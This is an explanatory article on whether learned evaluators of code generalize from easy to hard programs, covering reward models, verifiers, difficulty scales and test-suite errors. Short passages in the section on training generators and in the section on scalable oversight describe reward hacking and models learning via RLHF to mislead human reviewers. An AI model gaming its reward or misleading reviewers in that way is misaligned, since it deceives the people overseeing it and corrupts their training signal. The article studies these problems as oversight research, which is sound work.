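# Easy-to-hard generalization of learned evaluators for code

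## Learned evaluators of code and the easy-to-hard question

A learned evaluator of code is a language model trained to judge programs. Given a task description and a candidate program, it returns a score or a written account of the program's bugs. Developers use evaluators to pick the best of several programs written by another model, the generator, and to train the generator. Easy-to-hard generalization means good performance on hard cases after training with labels on easy cases only. For an evaluator, the question is whether its judgments stay reliable on programs harder than those it had labels for.

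### One task, two programs

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced HumanEval, a set of 164 hand-written Python problems. Problem 58 asks for a function that returns the elements two lists share, sorted and without duplicates. This program is correct:

```python
def common(l1, l2):
    common_elements = list(set(l1).intersection(set(l2)))
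    common_elements.sort()
    return common_elements
```

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, printed an answer from ChatGPT that differs only in its last line, `return list(set(common_elements))`. A Python set removes duplicates but doesn't preserve order, so the program loses the sorted order when it converts the list to a set again after sorting it.

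A unit test runs a program on one fixed input and compares the output with the expected one. On the lists [5, 3, 2, 8] and [3, 2], both programs return [2, 3] and pass. When both lists are [6, 8, 1], the correct program returns [1, 6, 8] and the wrong one returns [8, 1, 6]. The wrong program passed the first test by luck. Python stores a small set of small whole numbers by their remainder after division by 8, so 2 and 3 happen to come out in order, while 8 comes out before 1 and 6. A unit test therefore shows only whether a program is right on the input it tries. Chen and colleagues followed the usual convention of counting a program as correct if it passes all the tests in a set.

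A reward model is execution-free, meaning that it reads a program without running it, and it returns a score meant to rise with the program's quality. For the pair above, it might give the correct program 0.94 and the wrong one 0.91 (made-up scores). That ranks the pair correctly, but accepting every program that scores above 0.5 would let both through. The score also doesn't indicate what is wrong with a program.

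A generative verifier writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained models to check a solution step by step and then answer the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" The score is the probability the model assigns to "Yes", and averaging it over several separately generated chains of reasoning makes it steadier. Given the wrong program, a good generative verifier would follow the list through the sort and into the second set, note that the order is lost, and answer "No". Zhang and colleagues give the example of a school arithmetic problem where a solution overlooks the word "each". A score-only reward model gave that solution 0.999, while their generative verifier wrote out the faulty step, corrected it and rejected the answer. They chose the example to illustrate the format, so it doesn't show how often written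 reasoning helps.

A critic writes a critique that points to specific bugs. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), the critics attach each comment to a quoted piece of the answer. For the wrong program, a useful critique would quote the last line and explain that converting the list to a set discards its order. The correct program also tests the critic, because a critic can write a fluent comment about a bug that does not exist.

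### How an outcome reward model learns

The standard way to train a learned evaluator comes from mathematics. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had a generator write 100 solutions to each training problem. They labelled each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, then trained a second model to output the probability that a given solution is correct. *V-STaR* (2024) calls this kind of verifier an outcome-supervised reward model, which is shortened to outcome reward model (ORM). For programs, the labels usually come from unit tests, and a program counts as right only if it passes them all.

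The model outputs a probability r that a program is right. In Zhang and colleagues' formulation, the training penalty is −log r when the program is right and −log(1 − r) when it is wrong. If r is 0.9, the penalty is about 0.1 for a right program and about 2.3 for a wrong one. When the program is wrong, training adjusts the model's weights so that similar programs score lower. Over many thousands of labelled programs, the scores come to separate the right ones from the wrong ones.

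The label doesn't show where a bug is or why it matters. An evaluator can lower its penalty by using any feature that happens to separate correct from incorrect programs in the training set, such as whether the code really sorts or whether it is short and tidy. These two features may work equally well on easy programs, but their accuracy can differ on hard ones, so good scores on the training distribution do not settle the easy-to-hard question. The labels can also be wrong. If the test suite included only the lucky input above, ChatGPT's program would be labeled correct in the training set.

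### Selecting programs and training generators

The simpler use of an evaluator is best-of-N selection. A generator randomly samples N programs for the same task, the evaluator ranks them, and the user gets the top one. Chen and colleagues give the example of an autocomplete tool, where the programmer supplies a prompt but no unit tests and should see only one suggestion. Selection doesn't change the generator, so it can succeed only if at least one of the N programs is correct. The evaluator must then rank a correct program above every wrong one. A larger N makes it more likely that the batch contains a correct program, but also that it contains a wrong one that the evaluator overrates.

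The other use of an evaluator is to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. The generator writes programs, the evaluator scores them, and a training algorithm changes the generator's weights so that high-scoring programs become more probable. This cycle repeats many thousands of times. *CodeScaler* (2026) is a reward model built for both reinforcement learning and best-of-N selection.

An evaluator has to do more in training than in selection. Often every program in a batch is wrong, but the generator can still learn if the less wrong ones score higher, so the evaluator needs to rank the whole batch well, not just pick the best program. Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) therefore measure the two abilities separately in *Aletheia*, with one metric for picking the single correct program and another for ordering all the candidates. The generator also changes in response to the scores,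 so if the evaluator overrates programs with confident comments, the generator will write such comments more often. This is reward hacking, in which the generator raises its reward without doing the intended task any better.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's outputs, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the generator trains against that reward model. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities: the true reward, such as whether a program is correct; the rating that a person with limited time would give; and the automatic approximation of that rating used in training. A reviewer who tries ChatGPT's program on two short lists and sees both sorted will approve it. A reward model fitted to many such approvals will approve similar programs, and the generator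 will learn to write them.

### The supervision problem

RLHF depends on people being able to tell good work from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. Nobody could reliably judge whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. Human labels are therefore trustworthy on tasks that people can check, but much of a stronger model's value lies in tasks too hard for them to check. The wider problem of giving a model a good training signal when its outputs are hard to assess is called scalable oversight.

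Easy-to-hard generalization is one possible solution. Developers collect labels only where they trust them and rely on the trained model to apply what it has learned to harder tasks. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, studied question-answering models and distinguished easy from hard data by people's ability to label it correctly. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, applied the idea to evaluators. They trained an evaluator on easy tasks, then used it to select or reward a generator's attempts at hard ones. They expected this to work because of the old observation that checking an answer is easier than producing it.

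In weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues study, the labels do cover the hard tasks, but they come from a supervisor who makes mistakes. In their experiments, a small model stands in for the human supervisor, and a much larger model trains on its labels, errors included. The hope is that the larger model will outperform the small one.

The two set-ups can fail in different ways. A model that learns from a weak supervisor may learn to reproduce the supervisor's errors. A model that learns from clean labels on easy tasks has no errors to copy, but nothing in its training labels shows it what a correct answer to a hard task looks like. The usual yardsticks differ as well. Hase and colleagues measure how much of the benefit of hard training data a model gets from easy data alone:

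(easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

The ratio uses three scores on the hard test set, measured after training on easy data, after training on hard data, and with no training on the task. If the untrained model scored 40%, the easy-trained one 55% and the hard-trained one 60%, the result would be (55 − 40)/(60 − 40), or 75%. Burns and colleagues use a ratio of the same form, but with the weak supervisor's score in place of the untrained model's, so results on the two measures are not comparable.

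Real human labelling is probably a mixture of the two, since reviewers get gradually worse as difficulty increases. Burns and colleagues observe that a natural way for weak labels to go wrong is to be good on easy examples and poor on hard ones. Discarding the labels above some level of difficulty turns the weak-to-strong problem into an easy-to-hard one, but leaves the harder examples with no labels.

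### Why researchers use code

Testing whether an evaluator works on tasks beyond those it has labels for requires correct answers to those tasks. These may not exist for an essay or a business plan, but code often has hidden tests, which the generator does not see. *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) describes HumanEval as counting a solution correct only if it passes every hidden test when run in an isolated sandbox. A researcher can therefore train an evaluator on easy problems with test results as labels, have it judge programs for hard problems without giving it their test results, and then run the hard problems' tests to see how often it was right.

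These experiments only simulate the supervision problem, because their "hard" problems are ones for which people were able to write tests. They can show how an evaluator's accuracy changes as difficulty rises, but it is an extrapolation to assume that the same trend continues on problems for which no one can write tests.

Anyone who has tests could use them instead of a learned evaluator. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for software, recommends this and calls execution the most faithful reward wherever it is available. But execution is often unavailable. Venkatkrishna and colleagues point out that self-contained programs with tests are scarce even in curated collections of competition problems, that writing tests by hand does not scale, and that it is hard to automatically generate tests that cover the important cases. Building an environment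 in which the code will run can also be laborious. Tests are also fallible, as ChatGPT's program showed earlier.

### Five meanings of "harder"

ChatGPT's program also shows why "harder" needs a more exact meaning. The problem is for beginners, but the right and wrong programs differ by a single expression, and Liu and colleagues remark that the function looks correct at first glance. An evaluator could be reliable on beginners' problems in general and still fail on this pair. Experiments on easy-to-hard generalization vary at least five things, and success with one does not imply success with the others.

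The most familiar change is to a harder problem. Sun and colleagues used APPS, a collection of programming problems in introductory, interview and competition tiers. They trained evaluators on the introductory tier and tested them on all three. Problem difficulty here means how hard a task is to solve, and it must always be defined for a particular population of solvers, since a problem that most students can't solve may be easy for a model, or the other way round.

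Comparing programs can also be harder when the problems stay the same but the wrong programs are closer to correct. Venkatkrishna and colleagues give an evaluator lists of two to five programs, exactly one of which is fully correct. The wrong programs pass at most half of the tests in the training lists, but between 70% and 90% in the hard lists.

A third possibility is that a stronger model writes the programs. The same researchers keep the easy gap in test results but take the programs from models with 27 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), while the training examples came from models with roughly 7 to 9 billion. A more capable generator may make different mistakes, or write wrong programs that look more professional. This matters particularly for reinforcement learning, because a generator that improves during training becomes stronger than the one its evaluator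 learned from.

Most professional programming consists of changing a repository, the full set of files that make up a piece of software, rather than writing one function from a description. A change may edit several files and break code in a file it doesn't edit, so the evaluator needs context that the change does not contain. Even when each line is simple, the change can be hard to evaluate because its correctness depends on so much other code.

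Finally, code can be hard in the sense that human reviewers misjudge it, whatever the problem's difficulty tier or the program's length. Wen and colleagues gave student programmers ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, let them write and run their own tests, and compared their verdicts with the results of the full APPS test suite. This meaning of "hard" is the closest to the supervision problem, because these are the cases where human labels would mislead an evaluator. Such cases are also difficult to study, because researchers can identify them only when they have a more reliable way to check correctness than the reviewer's judgment.

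## Measuring how hard a programming problem is

To train an evaluator on easy problems and test it on hard ones, a researcher first has to sort the problems by difficulty. Difficulty labels come from a website's own grading, contest results, the success rates of language models, or the hours a professional needs. These labels often disagree, so in the same experiment the gap between the easy and hard problems can be large on one scale and small on another. They also all measure how hard a problem is to solve, not how hard it is to judge someone else's solution, which is what an evaluator has to do.

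### The APPS tiers

For their 2024 experiments on evaluators, Sun and colleagues used APPS, a collection of 10,000 programming problems in three difficulty tiers. Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Coding Challenge Competence With APPS*, took the problems from Codewars, AtCoder, Kattis, Codeforces and other programming sites. Introductory problems, such as counting the vowels in a string, don't require complicated algorithms, and most programmers with one or two years of experience can solve them. Interview problems resemble the questions in technical job interviews and may involve trees or graphs. Competition problems are as hard as those in the most advanced school and university contests.

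| Tier | All problems | Training split | Test split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introductory | 3,639 | 2,639 | 1,000 |
| Interview | 5,000 | 2,000 | 3,000 |
| Competition | 1,361 | 361 | 1,000 |

Each website had its own difficulty scale, and Hendrycks and colleagues divided each scale into three tiers. On Kattis, problems rated below 3 became introductory, those from 3 to 5 interview, and those above 5 competition. A problem's tier therefore reflects one site's estimate of how hard it was for that site's users, plus a judgment about how the sites' scales compare.

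Sorting problems into tiers hides a good deal of variation. Kattis problems rated 2.9 and 3.1 fall into different tiers, while problems rated 3.1 and 4.9 fall into the same one. If one site supplies most of the introductory problems and another most of the competition problems, problems in different tiers will also tend to differ in the style of their source site. The format varies too. Some problems supply the header of a function to complete, and others require a whole program that reads its input and prints an answer.

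The order of the tiers also depends on how success is measured. The strongest model in the original experiments, GPT-Neo, had a strict accuracy (the share of problems whose program passes every test) of 3.9% on introductory problems, 0.57% on interview problems and zero on competition problems, which is the expected order. But on the average test pass rate (the share of a problem's tests that a program passes), the larger of two GPT-2 models scored 7.4% on introductory problems and 9.1% on interview problems, and the smaller one also scored higher on interview problems. A wrong program can pass some tests by luck, especially when the only possible answers are YES and NO, and lucky passes may be more common in some tiers than in others.

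### Contest ratings

Codeforces, a website that runs regular programming contests, places contestants and problems on a single numerical scale. It uses the Elo system, familiar from chess. As Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, explain, a problem rated d is one that a contestant rated d has a 50% chance of solving during the contest. For a contestant with any other rating r, the formula is:

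P(solve) = 1 / (1 + 10^((d − r)/400))

Suppose a contestant rated 1500 meets a problem rated 1900. The exponent is 400/400 = 1, so the chance of solving it is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9%. With the ratings swapped, the chance is about 91%. It depends only on the difference between the ratings. Each extra 400 points in the problem's favor multiplies the odds against the contestant by ten, so at 800 points the chance is 1 in 101.

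This makes a contest rating much more precise than a tier, but the rating describes difficulty for people who enter Codeforces contests and work against the clock. *CODEELO* (Quan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds that the 50% refers to the first time a contestant sees the problem. A rating doesn't fall when someone posts a solution online, even though the problem becomes easier for any person or model that has read the solution.

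Tier names can be confusing even when they are based on ratings. Zheng and colleagues call a problem easy if it is rated up to 2000, medium up to 3000, and hard above that. By the formula, a contestant rated 1500 would solve a problem rated 2000 about 5% of the time. Such a problem is easy for world-class contestants, who typically need about 15 minutes to solve it. "Easy" here therefore means something very different from "introductory" in APPS.

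Researchers also use the scale in the other direction, to rate models. Zheng and colleagues treat a model as a contestant of unknown rating, record which rated problems it solves, and look for the rating that best explains the results. In symbols, they choose the r that maximizes

Σ [y ln P + (1 − y) ln(1 − P)] − (r − μ)²/(2σ²)

Here y is 1 for a solved problem and 0 for a failed one, P comes from the Elo formula, and the last term pulls the estimate towards a prior guess μ, with a strength that depends on σ. Adjusting for problem difficulty can change which topic a model appears stronger on. OpenAI's o4-mini-high solved 75% of the problems on "two pointers", a technique for scanning a list from two positions, and only 37% of those on segment trees, a data structure for answering questions about ranges. But the segment-tree problems were harder, with an average rating of 2629 against 1777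 for two pointers. After the adjustment, the model was stronger on segment trees, with a rating of 2495 against 1923 on two pointers.

CodeElo, the benchmark that Quan and colleagues built, works from a model's place in a contest. Their program submits the model's solutions to Codeforces itself, with up to eight attempts per problem, and finds the rank m the model would have taken among the n human contestants. They then solve for r in

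m = Σ 1 / (1 + 10^((r − rᵢ)/400))

where rᵢ is the rating of contestant i. Each term is the chance that this contestant beats a model rated r, so the sum is the expected number of people who finish ahead, which in a large field is practically the model's rank. The right side falls steadily as r rises, and a simple search finds the answer.

A model's rating, and therefore which problems count as hard for it, depends heavily on how many attempts it gets and what tools it can use. Zheng and colleagues measured o4-mini's rating at its medium setting as 1793 with one attempt per problem and 2334 with ten. OpenAI had reported 2719 for o4-mini with several attempts and a terminal where it could run its code. By the Elo formula, going from 1793 to 2719 raises the chance of solving a problem rated 2300 from about 5% to about 92%.

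### Difficulty from records of attempts

Where no official rating exists, researchers can estimate one from who tried a problem and who solved it. Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024) did this for six datasets in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, because earlier studies of easy-to-hard generalization, including the one by Hase and colleagues, had relied on coarse difficulty levels. Their Codeforces set contains 7,663 problems. They treat each attempt as a game between the contestant and the problem. The problem's rating falls when the contestant solves it and rises when the contestant fails, and it rises more if the contestant is strong.

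The rating method is Glicko-2, an extension of Elo. It gives each player a rating, a rating deviation and a volatility. The deviation measures how uncertain the rating is and shrinks as the player competes more often. The volatility measures how much the rating tends to fluctuate. Glicko-2 also accounts for the time between contests. This suits Codeforces because contestants improve, so a failure in someone's first month is weaker evidence that a problem is hard than a failure three years later.

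Ding and colleagues rescale the difficulty scores to run from 0 to 1. Finding the smallest number above n that k divides scores 0.062, while finding the longest piece of text that occurs twice in a string scores 0.204. A problem about the cheapest network connecting a set of points scores 0.583, which is already at about the 90th percentile. The first score has an uncertainty of 0.122, about twice the score itself, so the data don't firmly establish which of the first two problems is easier. If a researcher splits the set at a fixed score, some problems near the cutoff will probably be on the wrong side.

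Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *OJBench*, use a simpler formula for 73 problems from the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), where university teams compete:

score = (accepted submissions / all submissions) × (teams that tried / all teams)

The score multiplies the share of submissions that pass by the share of teams that try the problem, so a higher score means an easier problem. The second factor reflects how approachable the problem looked, since teams choose what to attempt. Problems that score 0.4 or above count as easy, those at 0.1 or below count as hard, and the rest are medium. Suppose 60 of 100 teams try a problem and make 120 submissions, of which 30 pass. The score is 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15, which is medium. If only ten teams try another problem and all ten solve it on their first submission, it scores 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 and counts as hard. The other 90 teams may have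 rightly judged that it was beyond them, or it may have had a long description and they ran out of time. The formula also ignores how strong the teams are, so the same problem would look easier at a world final than at a regional round.

The other 159 problems in OJBench come from China's National Olympiad in Informatics. Their difficulty labels come from a vote among contestants who solved them, which excludes those who tried and failed. The "hard" label in OJBench therefore draws on two populations and two kinds of evidence.

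### Item response theory and average solve rates

Language models can take the place of contestants. The crudest measure is the average solve rate: run many models on a problem, several times each, and take the share of correct attempts. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (a different Sun and Yu from those behind the 2024 evaluator experiments), argue that this is not enough, because it ignores how capable the models that failed were. They use item response theory (IRT), a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each question together. In its simplest form, a model with ability θ solves a problem of difficulty b with probability

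P(solve) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

If ability θ is 1 and difficulty b is 2, the chance of success is 1/(1 + e), or about 27%. This formula gives the same curve as Elo, with 400 Elo points equal to about 2.3 units of ability. For multiple-choice questions, Ding and colleagues add a guessing probability c, which makes the chance c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^−(θ − b)). With four options and c = 0.25, the 27% rises to about 45%. Programming problems rarely need this term, because random text almost never passes a set of tests.

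Average solve rates can mislead when different models attempted different problems. If five weak models solve one problem 40% of the time and five strong models solve another 40% of the time, the second is harder, but the averages are the same. Item response theory (IRT) can separate the two problems because it accounts for the models' abilities. When every model attempts every problem equally often, though, the simplest IRT model ranks the problems exactly as the average does, because each difficulty estimate depends on the problem's results only through its total number of successes. IRT then changes only the spacing between the problems.

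In either form, the population is the set of models the researcher chose. For most of their benchmarks, Sun and colleagues (2026) picked 12 models, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters, and gave each up to 32 attempts per problem. A wide range matters because when no model solves a problem, the results don't show whether it is slightly or vastly too hard for the strongest one. Adding stronger models later may also change how the problems rank by difficulty, whereas the results of a past contest are fixed.

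### The time a skilled person needs

Contest ratings and IRT both need many attempts at the same task, which is impractical for a job that takes a professional two days. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, measures difficulty by how long people with relevant expertise take. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced its best-known figure, the 50% time horizon, which is how long people take on tasks that a model has a 50% chance of completing. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.5 a horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes. That is the time people take, and the model may work much faster or slower.

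In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's update adds tasks estimated to take people far longer than those in the original suite. METR's original plot showed the length of tasks that leading models could complete doubling every four months. A fixed set of "eight-hour tasks" can therefore go from mostly unsolved to mostly solved within a year, while remaining just as difficult for people.

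Time can be used to measure the difficulty of ordinary software work as well as puzzles. But a task can take a long time because it needs either a rare idea or a lot of routine typing, and an evaluator may find these very different to judge. Measurements are also sparse for the longest tasks. METR (2026) reported in January that its suite of 228 tasks included 31 of eight hours or more, and that it had timed people on only five of those, while the rest had estimated times. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval was 2.3 times the central estimate, down from 4.4 times under the previous, smaller suite.

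### Where the scales disagree

Difficulty ratings based on human performance can be badly wrong for a model. Zheng and colleagues found that people perform fairly evenly across topics, whereas models vary widely. For example, o4-mini-high rated 2495 on segment trees but only around 1500 on interactive problems, in which a program exchanges messages with the judge. With these ratings, the Elo formula gives the model about a 95% chance of solving a segment-tree problem rated 2000 and about a 5% chance of solving an interactive problem with the same rating, although the two are equally hard for people. Most models also rated below 1500 on greedy and game-theory problems, which usually depend on one short insight, and did better where a well-known template applies. These models date from spring 2025, so the gaps may have narrowed, but a newer model's weak topics may still differ from people's.

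Model-based and human rankings of difficulty partly agree. Ding and colleagues showed people pairs of questions and asked which was harder. The majority agreed with the IRT ranking from language models on 94% of school arithmetic pairs, about 74% of science pairs and 73% of common-sense reasoning pairs. Guessing would give 50%. Many participants said they had trouble ranking the science and common-sense pairs, so some of the disagreement may come from the human answers. None of these datasets contained code.

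Difficulty is also hard to judge from a problem's text, partly because it can depend on the size of the input. In an example problem from APPS, the input is a string of up to 65,000 digits, and the solver must count the substrings that are even numbers. A beginner could write two short loops to check every substring, but this would be too slow for the longest strings, which have about 2.1 billion substrings. The fast solution relies on noticing that a number is even if its last digit is, so an even digit in position i ends exactly i even substrings. If the limit were 100 digits, the loops would be fast enough and the solver wouldn't need this insight.

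Tabib and Deedar (2025), in *Toward Trustworthy Difficulty Assessments*, asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, to label 1,825 problems from the practice site LeetCode as Easy, Medium or Hard. It matched the site's label 37.75% of the time, compared with 86% for LightGBM, a classifier built from decision trees. Of the 385 Hard problems, GPT-4o labelled 321 Easy and only 21 Hard. When they asked GPT-4o to write 385 new Hard problems and then label them, it labelled 384 of them Medium.

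GPT-4o's 37.75% and LightGBM's 86% are not fully comparable because the two models had different inputs. GPT-4o received only a description from which Tabib and Deedar had removed or paraphrased the numerical details, while LightGBM also had the input limits and the acceptance rate, the share of submissions that pass. The acceptance rate reflects how people actually fared, so it gave LightGBM part of the answer. The result does show that GPT-4o, using the words alone with one fixed prompt and no written reasoning, did little better than the 33% expected from random guessing. Researchers should check labels of that kind against people's attempts at the problems before using them to build an easy-to-hard split.

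A model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while reading a problem, may contain information about difficulty that doesn't appear in its output. In *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, Lugoloobi and Russell (2025) trained linear probes on 60 models. A linear probe is a weighted sum of activations, with weights fitted to predict the difficulty score. The best probes ranked unseen problems with a correlation of 0.88 for mathematics contests and 0.81 for Codeforces, where 1 would be a perfect ranking. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems whose difficulty scores come from the success rates of language models, the best correlation was 0.58.

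Lugoloobi and Russell conclude that models represent human difficulty better than model difficulty. They may be right, but their datasets differ in more than the source of the labels. GSM8K covers a much narrower range of difficulty than contest mathematics, which makes any ranking of its problems harder to predict. The Codeforces problems and their ratings are also public, so a model might have partly memorized them. A second experiment avoids some of these doubts by following one small mathematics model through reinforcement learning. As the model's accuracy rose, the probe for human difficulty improved and the probe for model-based difficulty got worse. This fits the point about ageing labels, since scores from older models describe a newer one less and less well, though the experiment did not test code directly.

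The distribution of difficulty within a benchmark matters as well as the individual labels. If two models tie on easy problems and differ on hard ones, they will get nearly equal scores on a benchmark full of easy problems. Sun and colleagues (2026) place each benchmark's problems on a difficulty scale from 0 to 1 and treat the score as an average over those points. They then compute how far the problems would have to move, on average, to match a target distribution, which is an even spread unless another is specified. For HumanEval this distance is 0.148. They prove that the resulting error in the average gap between two models is at most L times the distance, where L is the fastest rate at which the gap changes with difficulty. If the gap grows steadily by 50 percentage points from one end of the scale to the other, L is 0.5 and HumanEval could misstate the average gap by up to 7.4 points.

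The researchers also look for gaps in the difficulty scale, where a benchmark has no problems. HumanEval's widest gap covers 16.5% of its range. A model could get much better at problems of that difficulty without its score changing, no matter how often the test was repeated. Similarly, if an evaluator's accuracy collapses somewhere inside the gap, the results can show only that accuracy was high below the gap and low above it. The researchers rescale each benchmark separately, however, so 0.5 on HumanEval and 0.5 on a set of olympiad problems are not the same difficulty. An uneven spread is also not a flaw if a benchmark's users want that mix of difficulties.

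### What a sound easy-to-hard split needs

The choice of whose difficulty to measure should depend on the research question. If the easy problems represent those that people can label reliably, the split should use difficulty for humans, ideally people like the labellers. If the question is whether an evaluator can judge programs for problems it couldn't solve itself, the evaluator's own solve rate is the better measure. A split can go from easy to hard by one measure but not the other, as with the segment-tree and interactive problems, so it helps to report both.

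The gap in difficulty between training and test problems must be larger than the errors in the difficulty labels. Neighbouring APPS tiers meet at a cut-off, so a study that trains on one and tests on the next will include many problems of nearly the same difficulty in both sets. Leaving out problems of intermediate difficulty is safer. With Codeforces ratings, a researcher could train on problems rated up to 1500 and test on those rated above 2300. Contestants who solve half the problems rated 1500 would solve about 1% of those rated 2300.

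The test set also needs enough hard problems. If an evaluator picks a correct program on about half of 100 problems, the 95% margin of error is roughly plus or minus 10 percentage points. With 1,000 problems, it is about 3 points. Problems that the generator never solves don't count, because they offer no correct program to select. In the experiments by Zheng and colleagues, every model scored zero on the hard tier, so best-of-N selection among those models' programs could not have tested an evaluator there. The training set needs hard problems too, because the ratio that Hase and colleagues use requires a comparison model trained on hard data. The original APPS training split has only 361 competition problems.

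Contamination, the presence of test problems or their solutions in a model's training data, can make a hard problem easy without changing its difficulty label. Zheng and colleagues collected problems during live contests, before any solution appeared online, and Quan and colleagues tested only on contests from May to November 2024. These precautions work only for models trained before the contests. A problem that was new in 2024 may be in the training data of any model from 2026, and the check has to cover the evaluator as well as the generator. Recent problems may also differ in kind from older ones. Zheng and colleagues saw three models' ratings drop sharply in recent contests, and they suggest that, to deter cheating, organizers may have started choosing tasks that exploit models' weaknesses.

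Topic is the easiest of these conditions to overlook. In LiveCodeBench Pro, segment-tree problems have an average rating of 2629 and dynamic-programming problems 2431, while string problems average 1595 and ad hoc problems 1578. Splitting by rating alone would put much of the string and ad hoc material into the training set and much of the rest into the test set. An evaluator that failed the test might then have failed because the problems were harder or because its training included no segment-tree problems. Ratings vary enough within each topic for researchers to match topics across the two sets, but this would leave few problems to work with, since only 38 of the benchmark's 584 problems involve segment trees.

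## What unit tests establish about a program

A program that passes a test suite has produced the expected output on every input in the suite, within the time and memory limits. It may still be wrong on an untested input, as ChatGPT's program for finding shared list elements was, or too slow on a larger or more awkward one.

*HardTestGen* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster about building tests, gives an example from the contest site AtCoder. The input is a row of squares with heights. A player can keep stepping right as long as the next square is no higher than the current one, and the task is to find the longest possible walk. A simple program that counts the steps from every starting square always gets the right answer. On 100,000 squares of random height, it makes fewer than 200,000 comparisons because most walks end almost at once, so it would pass a suite of random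 inputs. But if the heights fall all the way from left to right, it makes about 5 billion comparisons and exceeds the time limit.

Test suites also reject some correct programs. This happens when a test input violates the problem's input constraints, or when a problem has several right answers and the suite accepts only one.

### A rival signal and an answer key

Research on learned evaluators uses tests in two ways. Tests are an alternative to the evaluator for selecting or rewarding programs, and they also provide the labels used to train the evaluator and score its judgments.

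When a test suite accepts a wrong program, the harm depends on how the suite is used. If a developer uses it to select programs, the user may get a wrong program. If it supplies the labels for training and scoring evaluators, the evaluator trains on a false label, and a better evaluator that rejects the program is marked wrong.

Scoring programs with the same tests used to select them hides any errors in those tests. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, selected programs with HumanEval's original tests and scored them with HumanEval+, a much larger suite that Liu and colleagues built for the same problems. If they had used the original tests for scoring too, every selected program would have counted as correct.

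### Where the 60% and 46% figures come from

*HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) states that 60% of the programs that pass the APPS tests are wrong, and that 46% of those that pass the tests in CodeContests, another collection of contest problems, are correct but too slow. It gives no method for either number, but both match a table in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022), which introduced CodeContests.

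Li and colleagues used a model with 1 billion parameters to sample 200 programs per problem for HumanEval, 10,000 for APPS and a million for CodeContests. For each dataset, they randomly picked 50 problems that the model had solved according to the tests, and examined one passing program per problem by hand.

| Tests | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|
| APPS | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 30% | not applicable |
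| CodeContests, before extra tests and filtering | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, as released | 4% | 46% |

The 46% includes the 4% of programs that were wrong, so only about 42% were correct but slow. With 50 programs per row, the margin of error on the larger figures is about 14 percentage points either way. The choice of programs matters more than this margin of error. A small model that gets a million attempts at a problem has a million chances to pass by luck, so these figures describe the accepted programs of a weak generator sampled very heavily, not the share of wrong programs among everything that passes APPS.

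They also differ from the false positive rate, the share of wrong programs that a suite accepts. If correct programs are rare enough, a suite that rejects 99.9% of wrong programs can still accept more wrong programs than correct ones.

### Error rates measured on human submissions

*CodeContests+* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often the tests for CodeContests problems reject correct programs and accept incorrect ones. It used 1.72 million submissions to 10,166 problems, with up to 100 correct and 100 incorrect submissions per problem. For each problem, it computed the true positive rate, which is the share of correct programs the tests accept, and the true negative rate, which is the share of incorrect programs they reject (one minus the false positive rate).

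On more than 4,000 problems, the original tests rejected at least 90% of the correct programs. The researchers found two main causes: many test inputs were invalid (only 67.1% of the generated ones passed a validity check), and the dataset had no way to recognize alternative correct answers. They wrote new tests and kept only the problems where the tests accepted at least 90% of correct programs and rejected at least 90% of incorrect ones. With about 98 new tests per problem, nearly twice as many problems met this standard as with the old tests.

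The filter is useful, but it still allows a false positive rate of up to 10%. That rate is measured on programs written by people, and a model's wrong programs may pass the tests more or less often.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *CodeHacker*, compared several test suites on 2,000 problems. Where judging means comparing the output with one expected answer, the CodeContests tests rejected 76% of wrong submissions, HardTests (He and colleagues) 79%, TACO 84%, and CodeContests+ 86%. Shi and colleagues then added inputs aimed at wrong submissions that weaker tests had accepted, which raised the rejection rate to 96%. That figure may overstate how well the new suite works if its tests are best at catching the bugs they were aimed at. Estimates also vary between studies. *CodeContests-O* (2026) reports a rate of 81.5% for the original CodeContests tests. *AetherCode* (2025) reports perfect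 rates for its expert-curated suites, but only on the solutions its makers collected.

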